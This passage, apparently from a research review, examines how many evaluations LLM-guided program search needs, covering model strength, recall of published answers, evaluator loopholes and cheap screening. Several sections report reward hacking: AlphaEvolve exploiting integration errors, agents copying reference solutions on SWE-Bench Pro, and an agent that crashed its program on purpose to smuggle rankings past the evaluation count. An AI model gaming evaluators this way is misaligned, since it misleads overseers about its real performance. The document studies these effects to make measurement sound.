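Yang and Shi found no clear gain from replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the larger GPT-4.1 on three tasks, whether the model edited the original or the best candidate. With the larger model, editing the best candidate still raised accuracy by 0.380. The larger model did not remove the need for feedback on these tasks, presumably because neither model could guess the hidden rules.

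LEVI's results also differ by task. Tanveer compared the usual mixture of small and larger models with the small model alone, at 50 cents of model calls per run. On a task about balancing work across processors, the mixture scored 63.9 and the small model 57.2, because the larger model introduced families of programs that the small one never found. On the database task, the small model alone scored slightly higher, 67.4 to 64.7. A good search method can therefore make a stronger model unnecessary when small refinements are enough, but it may still need one when progress depends on a new approach.

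A factorial experiment could measure this directly. It would run a weaker and a stronger model with both a simple and an elaborate method, using the same prompt hints, starting programs and evaluator throughout. Each run would continue until it reached a target that all four combinations can achieve, or until it hit a generous limit. The measure of interaction would be

R = (E_we × E_ss) / (E_ws × E_se),

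where E is the average number of evaluations to target, the first letter stands for the weak or strong model, and the second for the simple or elaborate method. R is 1 if the savings multiply, below 1 if they overlap and above 1 if they reinforce each other. In the example above, the overlapping case gives (250 × 500) / (1,000 × 250) = 0.5.

Such an experiment needs many runs. If the standard deviation of the number of evaluations across runs is about equal to the mean, the standard error of the logarithm of R is about 2/√n, with n runs per combination. Ten runs per combination would leave R uncertain by a factor of about 3.5, which is too imprecise to detect the overlap in the example. Eighty runs per combination, such as ten on each of eight tasks, would reduce this factor to about 1.55, assuming that R is similar across tasks.

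That makes 320 runs in total. *InferenceEvolve* (2026) describes a 96-run factorial experiment that included the main language model as a factor, so 320 runs look feasible for a task that takes little compute to evaluate. At 150 evaluations each, the runs would use 48,000 evaluations, which is practical for circle packing but not for laboratory tests that take days.

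## Known answers and flawed evaluators as causes of low counts

Even a well-designed factorial experiment would give misleading results if the stronger model had already learned the answer or exploited a flaw in the evaluator. In either case, the model would reach the target in few evaluations, but the reduction wouldn't carry over to an unsolved problem with a sound evaluator.

### When the answer may be in the training data

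The 26-circle record would be easy to memorise. A packing is only 78 numbers (two coordinates and a radius for each circle), or 52 if the program solves for the radii itself. The record sum and programs that reach it have been public since 2025. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, lists models with published knowledge cut-offs (the dates when their training data ends) as late as June 2026. The newest models may therefore have trained on the solutions.

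A model that reproduces the record packing in its first program needs one evaluation, but that count leaves out the evaluations earlier systems used to find the packing. Published reaction data could lower counts in chemistry in the same way.

A model can also benefit from remembering only that a certain score is possible. Georgiev and colleagues saw this with Nikodym sets in a plane of q² points, where smaller sets are better. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. When they stated in the prompt that a set leaving out about q^1.5 points existed, without describing it, AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a constant multiple of q^1.5 points.

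Remembering a method, unlike remembering an answer, also saves evaluations on new problems. A model that knows numerical optimisers work well on packing problems will need fewer evaluations on a new packing problem, so this saving is a real benefit of a better prior.

Xing and colleagues took their evaluators and starting programs unchanged from OpenEvolve's public examples, so a model trained after those examples were published could have seen the exact task. Their own results are less exposed to this problem because the Qwen3 models came out in April 2025, shortly before Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve's record, although the earlier record of 2.6340 was already public. With the BaSE allocator, Qwen3-14B still averaged 1.0003 times the published reference score on circle packing. A model can therefore reach that score without having seen AlphaEvolve's solution.

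Ono Filho found that Claude Opus 5 produced its best construction for the distance problem in the first batch. This result is harder to interpret, because the model could have memorized the answer or could be good at geometry. Scores and evaluation counts alone can't show which explanation is right.

Georgiev and colleagues provide more direct evidence of recall. They tested AlphaEvolve on several inequalities whose best constants were already known. For the Hausdorff–Young inequality, the best function is a Gaussian (a bell curve). AlphaEvolve proposed it at once or after one or two iterations in every version they tried, which they attribute to the model recognising the problem. On a special case of the Gagliardo–Nirenberg inequality, AlphaEvolve found the right form within two iterations.

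On the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, the models did not seem to connect the scoring formula with the published solution. AlphaEvolve began with bounds below 1 and reached 1.5080 after a large search, short of the known optimum of about 1.5675. The contrast suggests that recalling a known answer can cut a search to a few steps. But the Hardy–Littlewood solution is also harder to guess, because natural candidates such as Gaussians are not optimal, so recall may explain only part of the difference.

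### What a sound check for recall needs

Hiding a problem's name may not stop a model from drawing on what is already known about it. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a task based on the prime number theorem, which describes how often prime numbers occur, but said only that the hidden scoring function was related to number theory. AlphaEvolve still identified the Möbius function, a standard tool for this problem, as important. It scored 0.938, compared with the 0.9926 that mathematicians had already reached by the same method. Without a matching run that named the problem, we can't tell how much the disguise affected the score.

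Altering the problem is a better check. Packing the circles into a rectangle with unusual proportions would be safer than changing 26 circles to 27, because public tables such as the Packomania website list the best known packings for many numbers of circles. The altered problem should also be about as hard as the original. Researchers can test this with a model that predates the published solution.

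Suppose the older model needs 400 evaluations on both versions of the problem, while the newer one needs 20 on the original and 200 on the altered version. The newer model needs fewer evaluations by a factor of 20 on the original, but only by a factor of 2 on the altered version. The remaining factor of 10 is probably due to recall.

Problems posed after the model's training cut-off protect better against recall, provided that they aren't close copies of older ones. If a problem is unsolved, the model can't recall a complete solution. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single Python script that downloads the current Packomania records and tries to beat them, with one model call per iteration. The paper claims ten new records at a total cost of $28. A model can't beat a record by copying it, but it could start from a remembered packing and improve it slightly.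 A careful test would also check how closely the new packing resembles the old one.

### How a loophole lowers the count

Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited weaknesses in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. One weakness arises when a condition must hold everywhere but the evaluator checks it only at separate points. For example, an evaluator might test whether a function is never negative between 0 and 1 by checking 101 evenly spaced points. The function −sin²(100πx) would pass because it equals zero at all of those points, but it is negative everywhere between them. If negative values improve the score, the search will favour programs that produce functions like this.

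The first problem the team tried was another autocorrelation inequality, for which AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular function that received an impossibly high score by exploiting errors in the evaluator's numerical integration. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes. The evaluator can integrate these exactly, which leaves no integration errors to exploit.

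Loopholes in an evaluator make evaluation counts misleading because a search stops at its first apparent success. Suppose 0.1 percent of proposals really solve the problem and another 2 percent exploit the evaluator. The search then stops after about 48 evaluations on average, instead of the 1,000 needed to find a real solution, and about 95 percent of the apparent successes are false. If a stronger model solves the problem no more often but exploits the evaluator in 4 percent of its proposals, the average falls to about 24, so the model seems twice as efficient.

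An exploit with a very high score is likely to become a parent for later programs, so the search may spend the rest of its budget refining the exploit.

A stricter evaluator prevents some of this but usually takes longer to run. For the uncertainty inequality, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast check using ordinary rounded arithmetic with a slower, more reliable one using exact fractions. Another option is to run the exact check only after the search, as *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) does for a search in which each evaluation takes about five hours on one graphics processor. A separate program converts the best solution to exact fractions and recalculates the result, rounding any remaining approximations in the safe direction.

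A final check makes the reported result trustworthy, but the evaluation count may still be unreliable. If the first candidate to reach the target fails the exact check, the count should continue until a later candidate passes. ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing search is a mild example because it needed more samples when the check allowed no error.

### Do more capable models exploit evaluators more often?

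The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 successful attempts by AI agents, mostly on coding tasks. They used language-model judges to look for evidence that an agent had knowingly gained credit improperly, most often by finding a reference solution that the benchmark had left accessible.

On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a confirmed violation rose from 24 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73 percent for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. Among GPT models, it rose from 2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 68 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

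Part of the fall for Claude comes from how the rate is calculated. A model that stops exploiting a task may fail it, and the rate excludes failed tasks. On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the rate still fell from 67 percent for Fable 5 to 11 percent for Fable 5.1, so most of the improvement remains. But Luo, Luu and colleagues did not standardise the agents' access to the internet or to the projects' version histories, and they present the comparison as descriptive.

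*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend with a different measure, the gap between an agent's scores on visible and hidden tests. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps, though even the best had some gap. Both weak and strong models scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, so a search that used only those tests could miss a stronger model's real advantage.

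*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates ranging from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. GPT-4o, an older and less capable model than either Claude, had a rate of only 0.9 percent. Capability alone therefore doesn't predict how often a model exploits an evaluator. The model's training and the opportunities a task offers probably matter too.

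These studies measure how often agents exploit a task, not how many evaluations a search runs before it finds a loophole. Even a low rate matters in a long search. If 1 percent of proposals exploit the evaluator, a search of 500 proposals has a 99 percent chance of including at least one, and the search will keep that proposal if it scores high.

### Sixty-eight open problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on problems where recall of a full solution or a weak evaluator is unlikely to explain success. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website of problems posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, looking for the most interesting and difficult ones.

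A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The checker runs separately from the model's workspace, requires the original statement, allows only Lean's standard assumptions and verifies the whole proof from scratch. These safeguards make it much harder to exploit than a numerical score.

Each model had one attempt per problem, and each attempt ended at $300 of spending or 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

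On its own, a score of two to zero is weak evidence of which model is better. If each solved problem were equally likely to go to either model, Astra would get both one time in four. But Adamczewski and Bloom reran Astra on most of the problems, sometimes with larger budgets or a different agent set-up. The table shows every problem Astra solved at least once, whether in the benchmark run or a rerun.

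| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problems 74 and 126 are the two from the benchmark run. Not counting that run, which singled them out, Astra solved problem 74 in all five attempts and problem 126 in all three. With 95 percent confidence for each, its true success rate is above about 55 percent on problem 74 and above about 37 percent on problem 126.

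At those minimum rates, a single model as good as Astra would fail both problems about 28 percent of the time, but four such models would all fail both less than 1 percent of the time. At least one of the other models is therefore very probably worse than Astra on these two problems. The evidence that any particular model is worse is much weaker, because each model attempted each problem only once.

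The repeated solutions also make simple recall less plausible. On first inspection, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments and that the four proofs of problem 126 also used three. The model may still have combined known ideas, as mathematicians do, and some solutions may turn out to be small variations on existing methods.

The results don't show how many fewer evaluations Astra needed. If each Lean check of a draft proof counts as one evaluation, $300 could cover three long drafts or 300 short ones. Astra also costs about twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the same money buys about twice as much text from Sol. Even with one model, the cost of solving problem 74 varied almost sixfold. Epoch AI has published transcripts of some solutions, including the code that the model ran, so researchers could count the checks in those attempts.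 They still couldn't calculate a reduction relative to Sol, because Sol never reached the target.

A model may also find the right argument but run out of money while writing the proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance problem, which an OpenAI model resolved in an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

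The set won't stay free of known answers for long. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI plans to leave out problems solved before a future model's training cut-off and compare all models on the rest. That keeps the test fair, but having fewer problems will make small differences between models even harder to detect.

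Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project also has a set of open problems that each ask for a specific mathematical object, which a program written for that problem can check. These problems are closer to automated discovery than Lean proofs are, and a researcher could count every run of the checker. But the checkers are hard to write. Adamczewski and Bloom note that Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their checkers weren't reliable enough at detecting correct solutions. Epoch AI also estimates that 10 to 40 percent of these problems are unsolvable, so even a perfect model would never reach the target on some of them.

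## Adding knowledge and cheap checks before the costly evaluation

In a real search, outside knowledge about the answer saves evaluations and takes few resources to add, though it would spoil a test of a model's ability. A researcher can put a hint in the prompt, or have the system search the literature, run small experiments, or predict which candidates will fail. Each could raise the hit rate without a stronger model, but the evidence for them is uneven.

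### A hint about what is possible

The Nikodym experiment in the previous section shows that a useful hint can contain very little information. AlphaEvolve had stalled at sets that left out about q log q points until Georgiev and colleagues stated in the prompt that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible. After that, it eventually found several different constructions of about the same size as the known one for the case where q is the square of a prime.

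At q = 10,201 (101 squared), q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2) is about 1.03 million, so, leaving constants aside, the better sets omit about eleven times as many points. The exponent itself may have been informative, because q^(3/2) is a natural size for constructions that use the smaller number system with √q elements. The hint may also have kept the search from using its budget to refine a type of construction that could never reach that exponent.

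Georgiev and colleagues don't report how many evaluations either run used, so we can't calculate the factor by which the hint reduced them. In the sum over stages, the hint seems to have turned a stage with a hit rate near zero into an easy one. But the hint was known to be true because somebody had already found the construction, whereas on an open problem a researcher can only guess what is possible.

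More detailed hints don't always work immediately. In another experiment, AlphaEvolve received hints from a relevant paper and took a few hundred iterations to reproduce the paper's complicated construction in code, though the result slightly improved on the original.

Georgiev and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better with a user who was an expert in the problem. This is an impression from many projects, not a controlled comparison. They add that the system tries to get the most out of the user's advice while keeping its gist, so bad advice could plausibly keep a search within the wrong family of candidates.

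An expert can also build knowledge into the score. One of their problems asks for an arrangement of cylinders that all touch each other. Counting the touching pairs would give a near miss the same score as an arrangement that has the same count but is far from working. A score based on the distances between cylinders separates the two, and it made the search faster and more successful.

### Searching the literature

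If nobody on the team has the relevant knowledge, the system can look for it. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepEvolve, which searches the web before it writes each candidate. One model plans 5 to 10 queries and another summarises the results. A third proposes several ideas, rates them and writes up the best one with pseudocode. A coding model then edits the program, and a debugging model repairs it if it crashes.

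Liu and colleagues compared searches with and without the literature step on two tasks. In the circle task, the program has to handle every number of circles from 26 to 32, and the score is the average sum of radii, so scores aren't comparable with the 26-circle record. The molecular task is to improve a method for predicting drug side effects.

| Task | Starting score | Best without literature search | Best with literature search |
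|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 0.389 | 2.735, at generation 10 | 2.981, at generation 4 |
| Molecular prediction | 0.791 | 0.797, at generation 1 | 0.815, at generation 5 |

The table is evidence of better final scores, but it doesn't establish how many evaluations the literature search saved. A program's generation is the number of successive revisions between it and the starting program. A program at generation 4 could be the 5th or the 50th that the system evaluated, and the circle-packing run allowed up to 50 iterations. The better program in the first row therefore didn't necessarily take less than half the evaluations, even though its generation number is less than half the other's. On the molecular task, the better program had the higher generation number.

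It is also weak evidence about the cause. Liu and colleagues give one score per setting and don't report how much runs vary. Their baseline appears to be OpenEvolve, which may also lack DeepEvolve's debugging step. The search could also have found published packings, which would save evaluations here but not on an unsolved problem.

A good idea from the literature also has to be implemented correctly in code. Liu and colleagues note several that weren't. For an equation from fluid dynamics, the system wrote an advanced solver that the final program never called. For a task that involved reading chemical structures from images, one of the proposed training objectives was only a placeholder.

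The debugging step has a clearer effect on the number of runs. On a task about the breakdown of RNA vaccines, 13 percent of programs ran successfully without debugging, and 99 percent did after an average of 2.3 repairs. If each repair needs one more run, a working program takes about 3.3 runs with debugging and 7.7 without. On circle packing, where 54 percent of programs ran without repairs, the same calculation gives 1.6 runs with debugging and 1.9 without. Repairs help most when broken candidates are common, and when a crash wastes significant time or material.

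### Letting the agent run its own experiments

An agent can also create knowledge that isn't in any paper. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lets each agent write and run up to ten small analyses before it submits a program for official evaluation. The control removes the analysis tool but keeps the same archive, model and limit of 90 submissions, and otherwise the same prompts.

The two design tasks were bin packing and job-shop scheduling. In bin packing, the score is how many more bins the program uses than a theoretical minimum, as a percentage. In job-shop scheduling, the program decides which job a free machine takes next, and the score is the average lateness relative to a published rule. Lower scores are better on both. The agent can't see the official test cases, but it has a description of how they were generated, so it can make its own.

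The table shows average final scores over five runs. OpenEvolve had up to 180 evaluations per run. The last column shows how many official evaluations it took for the average score with experiments to match OpenEvolve's final average.

| Task and model | With experiments | Without experiments | OpenEvolve | Evaluations to match OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.42 | 5.54 | 5.74 | 7 |
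| Bin packing, GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.46 | 6.30 | 5.54 | 17 |
| Bin packing, Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.70 | 5.98 | 6.13 | 3 |
| Job shop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.840 | 0.970 | 0.911 | 19 |
| Job shop, GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.847 | 0.928 | 0.931 | 26 |
| Job shop, Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.820 | 0.981 | 0.978 | 8 |

The experiments improved the average score in all six cases, and the gain over the control was statistically significant in five. Dividing 180 by the last column suggests 7 to 60 times fewer evaluations, but that overstates the saving if OpenEvolve levelled off well before its last evaluation. A comparison with the control, which ran without experiments, would be cleaner, but Peng and colleagues don't report how many evaluations the agent with experiments needed to match the control's final score. In the three cases where the control finished behind OpenEvolve, the agent must have passed the control's final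 score before it matched OpenEvolve's, so within 17, 19 and 8 evaluations. The control runs used 91, including the starting program.

### Whether the hidden experiments should count

Those counts exclude the simulations an agent runs on its own before submitting, as one bin-packing run shows. Before its first submission, an agent using GLM-5.3-Flash generated 400 sequences of items and simulated the standard rule, which puts each item in the fullest bin that can hold it. Bins with less than 20 units of space left caused 58 percent of the waste, because no item is small enough to fit in them. The agent then estimated how much space a bin would end up wasting, given its current free space, and wrote a rule that places each item where it most reduces the expected waste. It tuned 13 numbers in that rule by repeated simulation. The official score improved from 6.553 to 5.392 percent in a single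 evaluation.

The official evaluation uses only 100 sequences, so each of the agent's own tests could involve more simulation than the evaluation it was meant to avoid. The tuning alone compared many versions of the rule. In terms of computation, the agent mostly moved evaluations outside the official count.

Even the control didn't fully prevent this. In one run without the analysis tool, an agent wrote a program that simulated about 150 rules as it loaded, then crashed on purpose to return their ranking in the error message. The whole attempt counted as one failed evaluation.

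Such experiments should count as evaluations if they use up the same resources as a full evaluation. If a chemist's agent tests ideas in a simulation and only the real reaction needs a technician, only the reactions should be counted. If the agent's small experiments need the same furnace as the full evaluation, they should be counted too. In mixed cases, each small experiment can be weighted by the resources it uses relative to a full evaluation.

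The saving depends heavily on how much an analysis counts relative to an evaluation. Peng and colleagues also tested the system on finding the equations behind 12 sets of data. With experiments, the system used 316 official evaluations and 1,857 analyses, while the control used 3,988 evaluations. If only evaluations count, the system used about 12.6 times fewer. If each analysis counts as much as an evaluation, the saving is only a factor of 1.8. The system also recovered 11 of the 12 equations, exactly or with negligible extra terms, compared with six for the control.

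These totals count every evaluation in a run, not the number needed to reach a target, and most agents with the analysis tool chose to stop early. Each method had only one run per problem. The comparison also doesn't isolate the ability to experiment, because the analysis scripts could read the training data and the control's programs could not.

One of the 12 problems does show how many submissions it took to reach the target. It describes a population whose growth rate rises and falls with a fixed frequency, and the evaluator's standard fitting method kept settling on the wrong frequency. With the analysis tool, the agents scanned possible frequencies in their own scripts. Two of the three found the exact equation with their first submission, after ten analyses each. In the control, one agent scanned through the official evaluator, one frequency at a time, and got close enough to meet the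 target at its 107th submission.

These savings depend on a cheap stand-in for the evaluator. On the design tasks, the agents could reproduce the test conditions almost exactly because the prompt described them. Laboratories can seldom simulate their own experiments that well. The analysis also raised the cost of model calls roughly 3- to 13-fold, to at most about $4.50 per run. Peng and colleagues didn't test whether the control could catch up if the same money went to more evaluations. They also didn't try stronger models, which might need fewer experiments or design better ones.

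### Scientific method without new information

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, built a system that makes an agent follow the scientific method, and found that most of its procedure didn't improve the results. The task was to write a program that finds motifs, the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. In every cycle, the agent had to state a hypothesis, predict the score, write the code, run the test and explain any difference between prediction and result.

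The system produced a program that outperformed STREME, a standard tool for the task. To find out why, Smith removed parts of the procedure in preregistered tests, with ten runs per version and 15 evaluations per run. All versions used the same model, GLM-4.7. Smith compared them with the best of 15 independent attempts by that model.

| Version | Average best score after 15 evaluations |
|---|---|
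| Full procedure | 0.794 |
| No scientific procedure | 0.846 |
| Best of 15 independent attempts | 0.846 |
| Minimal prompt | 0.890 |

The minimal prompt contained only the problem, the evaluation rules, a starting program and the last attempt. The full procedure did worse than independent attempts even though it used seven to eight times as many tokens. Smith had registered the prediction that removing parts could not help, so the reversal is exploratory. The difference between the full procedure and the minimal prompt is still large for ten runs each.

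The minimal prompt led in the 15 evaluations, which used a small set of synthetic data, but not on a harder test with real genomic data for 53 proteins. On that test, the best program from the minimal prompt scored 0.874, compared with 0.877 for the best from the full procedure and 0.876 for the best single attempt. Smith concludes that the agents were sampling what the model had already learned in training.

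That conclusion is too broad if it covers all experiments by agents. In AgenticEvolve, an analysis returned new facts, such as where the wasted space was, whereas Smith's worksheets mostly made the agent write more about results it already had. Some of Smith's data suggest that facts matter, too. Among the versions without the scientific procedure, the one with detailed feedback averaged 0.846 and the one that received only a single score averaged 0.811, although ten runs each are too few to tell whether the difference is real. The two papers also use different tasks and models, and Smith's is the work of one independent researcher.

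### Predicting a result before running it

A model that could predict which candidates will fail would save evaluations on any task, even without a simulator. Researchers make the same kind of judgement when they choose which training run to launch. Smith's agents had to predict a range of scores for each new program, and they were bad at it. In the five versions that included this step, the actual score fell inside the predicted range only 32 to 61 percent of the time. In four of the five, most of the scores outside the range were below it. The predictions didn't improve during a run, even though the agents could read their earlier ones.

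More accurate predictions weren't associated with better programs either. The version that didn't compare predictions with results had the least accurate predictions, at 32 percent, but its programs averaged 0.854, higher than those of the full procedure. The version without predictions averaged 0.843.

The predictions might still be useful for choosing candidates. A predictor that is always too optimistic by 0.05 gets every score wrong but still ranks the candidates correctly. Smith didn't test how well the predictions rank candidates. DeepEvolve relies on such a ranking when it rates several ideas and codes only one, but Liu and colleagues don't compare its choices with random ones.

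Simulation gave a much better prediction in the bin-packing run. The agent's rule wasted between 5.38 and 5.72 percent on four fresh sets of the agent's own sequences, and the official result was 5.392 percent. This is only one example, but it shows the advantage of basing a prediction on measurement rather than on the model's assessment of its own code.

### What a screen saves

A predictor used as a screen passes some candidates on for evaluation and discards the rest. Its value depends on the true-positive rate t, the share of good candidates it passes, and the false-positive rate f, the share of useless ones it passes. If the original hit rate is p, the hit rate among the candidates that pass is

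pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidates, of which 1 percent are good. The table shows what three hypothetical predictors would do.

| Predictor | Good candidates passed, of 10 | Useless candidates passed, of 990 | Hit rate after screening | Evaluations per good candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 990 | 1.0% | 100 |
| t = 80%, f = 20% | 8 | 198 | 3.9% | 26 |
| t = 60%, f = 40% | 6 | 396 | 1.5% | 67 |
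| t = 40%, f = 4% | 4 | 40 | 9.2% | 11 |

With the 80/20 predictor, the laboratory runs 206 evaluations instead of 1,000 and finds eight good candidates instead of ten, so it needs almost four times fewer evaluations per success. When successes are rare, this reduction is close to t/f, so a strict screen can save the most evaluations per success even if it discards six of the ten good candidates.

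Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge these predictors. A predictor that rejects every candidate is right 99 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the 80/20 predictor, but it would end the search because no candidate would reach the evaluation.

Screening requires more proposals. At t = 80 percent, the model has to write 125 candidates per success instead of 100, and the predictor has to assess all 125. If each proposal and each prediction costs 3 cents, screening saves money when an evaluation costs more than about 6 cents.

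Rejecting good candidates does more harm when those candidates have something in common. A search that needs several improvements may depend on an unusual approach at its last stage. If the predictor always rejects that approach, the search never reaches its target, however well the predictor works on average. These mistakes are also hard to notice. In the 80/20 example, only two of the 794 rejected candidates are good, so a laboratory would have to test about 400 rejects to find one.

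### When the proposer and the predictor share mistakes

The calculation assumes that the predictor's rates hold for the candidates it will judge. This is doubtful when the same model writes the candidates and predicts their results. The model already chose these candidates over others it could have written, and many of the useless ones are useless because of a mistake the model is likely to repeat when it predicts their results.

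Suppose 60 percent of the useless candidates rest on an error that the predictor also makes, so it passes all of these and 20 percent of the rest. The false-positive rate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. The screen passes 673 useless candidates along with the eight good ones, and each success takes 85 evaluations instead of 26. Most of the saving is lost, even though the predictor would still seem accurate on candidates written by someone else. The overestimates by Smith's agents fit this pattern, since the agents were predicting the scores of their own programs.

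A stronger model used in both roles would make fewer mistakes, but both roles would still share the ones that remained. A predictor from a different model family might help more if it makes different mistakes. A small real measurement, such as LEVI's reduced set of test cases, is safer still because its errors don't come from the model.

Preliminary checks have errors of their own, however, and a long search can produce candidates that exploit them. In one of Smith's runs, a program from early in the search scored 0.816 on the real genomic data, and one from the middle scored 0.844. By the end, the search had tuned its program so closely to the small synthetic set that the score on the real data fell to 0.699. A laboratory that screens with a preliminary test therefore needs to run the full evaluation at intervals, including on some candidates that the preliminary test ranks low.

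## Laboratory experiments that take days or cost dollars

Comparing models in a real chemistry or biology laboratory would take thousands of experiments, so most researchers simulate the search. They take a reaction or genetic screen that somebody has already measured in full, hide the results, and reveal each one when the proposer selects that experiment.

### Twenty experiments on a known reaction

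*Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 model settings from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with six versions of Bayesian optimization and with random choice, using six published sets of reactions. The proposer chooses a combination of ingredients, such as a base, a ligand and a solvent, and gets the result before choosing the next one. Each method ran 20 searches on each set, with a limit of 20 experiments per search.

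The table shows the median best result, in percent, for some of these methods. Each column is a standard reaction for joining two molecules, with the number of possible combinations in brackets. The first four have a single objective, while the last scores a trade-off between a wanted and an unwanted product.

| Method | Buchwald–Hartwig (4,608) | Amide coupling (648) | Reductive amination (768) | Suzuki yield (3,696) | Chan–Lam (1,920) |
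|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 100 | 95.6 | 62.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.7 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 94.0 | 48.5 |
| o3, high reasoning | 98.0 | 98.8 | 100 | 96.5 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5 | 83.0 | 92.7 | 100 | 97.0 | 44.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.2 | 97.9 | 99.0 | 93.0 | 40.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9 | 98.8 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.0 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 93.5 | 46.1 |
| Best Bayesian version | 89.4 | 92.8 | 100 | 96.2 | 74.9 |
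| Worst Bayesian version | 75.0 | 88.5 | 72.5 | 90.1 | 64.1 |
| Random choice | 84.0 | 91.0 | 99.0 | 94.2 | 58.4 |

On the sixth set, another Suzuki reaction, random choice already reached 100 percent, so no method could do better.

MacKnight and colleagues conclude that leading models match or beat Bayesian optimization on the five single-objective sets, most clearly where fewer than 5 percent of combinations work well. The clearest case is the Buchwald–Hartwig set, which has 47 options, including 24 additives. Twenty experiments are too few to test every additive even once, so a method that starts without chemical knowledge has little data to learn from.

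Bayesian optimization was sometimes a weak baseline. On reductive amination, the three versions without chemical descriptors (numbers that describe each molecule) reached only 72.5 to 76 percent, far below random choice. Adding descriptors raised the results to at least 99.5 percent. On the Buchwald–Hartwig set, however, the versions with descriptors did worse than random choice, so a chemist would have to know in advance which version to use.

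The choice of language model also mattered, but stronger models weren't reliably better. On the Buchwald–Hartwig set, GPT-5 did no better than random choice, while the older o3 reached 98 percent. But on the Suzuki yields, GPT-5 was among the best. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 98.9 to 85.8 percent on the Buchwald–Hartwig set when its reasoning level was set to medium. MacKnight and colleagues found no clear relationship between performance and model size or release date. Some models also wasted experiments by repeating earlier ones, which a simple check in the search method could prevent.

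These scores are for a fixed budget, so they don't directly measure how many experiments a model saves. The median best result from 20 random choices is roughly the yield that 3.4 percent of combinations exceed. If 0.5 percent of the Buchwald–Hartwig combinations reach 98 percent yield, random choice would need about 139 experiments for an even chance of finding one. The best models had about that chance within 20 experiments, which would be a sevenfold saving. The 0.5 percent is an assumption, but the example shows how a 14-point lead in yield can correspond to a large saving in experiments.

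Part of that saving may not carry over to ordinary laboratory work. The options in the Buchwald–Hartwig set include 16 aryl halides, starting materials that help determine the product. A model can raise its score by choosing an aryl halide that reacts easily, but a chemist who needs a particular product can't swap the starting materials.

Model usage for a search of 20 experiments cost about 16 cents with o3 and $2.14 with Claude Opus 4, so the model's price hardly matters when experiments take days or cost dollars.

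On the Chan–Lam set, the best language model reached 69.0 percent, while three versions of Bayesian optimization reached 74.9 percent. Half of the 18 model settings had lower medians than random choice. The set has about three measurements for each combination, and the score uses the least favourable. When MacKnight and colleagues used the most favourable measurement instead, several language models beat Bayesian optimization. The researchers suggest the models may give too much weight to a single good result when the repeats disagree.

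### Whether the models had seen the yields

All six sets come from published papers, so the models may have trained on the results. MacKnight and colleagues argue that the models are using general chemical knowledge, because they also did well on the amide couplings, a recent set that was unlikely to be in their training data. This is weak evidence against recall, because random choice reaches 91 percent on that set, amide coupling is very well studied, and the preprint with the data dates from 2024, before the newest models in the test were released.

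The other results could reflect either recall or general knowledge. The models had their largest lead on the Buchwald–Hartwig data, published in 2018, and trailed on the Chan–Lam data, published in 2025. The models may have seen the older data in training, but chemists have also studied the first reaction much more than the second. The Suzuki yields are also from 2018, yet the models had almost no lead there, although random choice already did well enough to leave little room for one. Memorising thousands of yields is much harder than memorising a packing of 26 circles, but a model might only need to remember which ligands and starting materials worked best.

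In one test, MacKnight and colleagues put the full Chan–Lam paper in the prompt and several models improved substantially, which suggests how much access to the source could help. Gemini 2.5 Flash then did better than Bayesian optimization even when scored on the least favourable measurement. The Chan–Lam paper's title includes the phrase "discovery of optimal conditions", so the prompt may have contained much of the answer.

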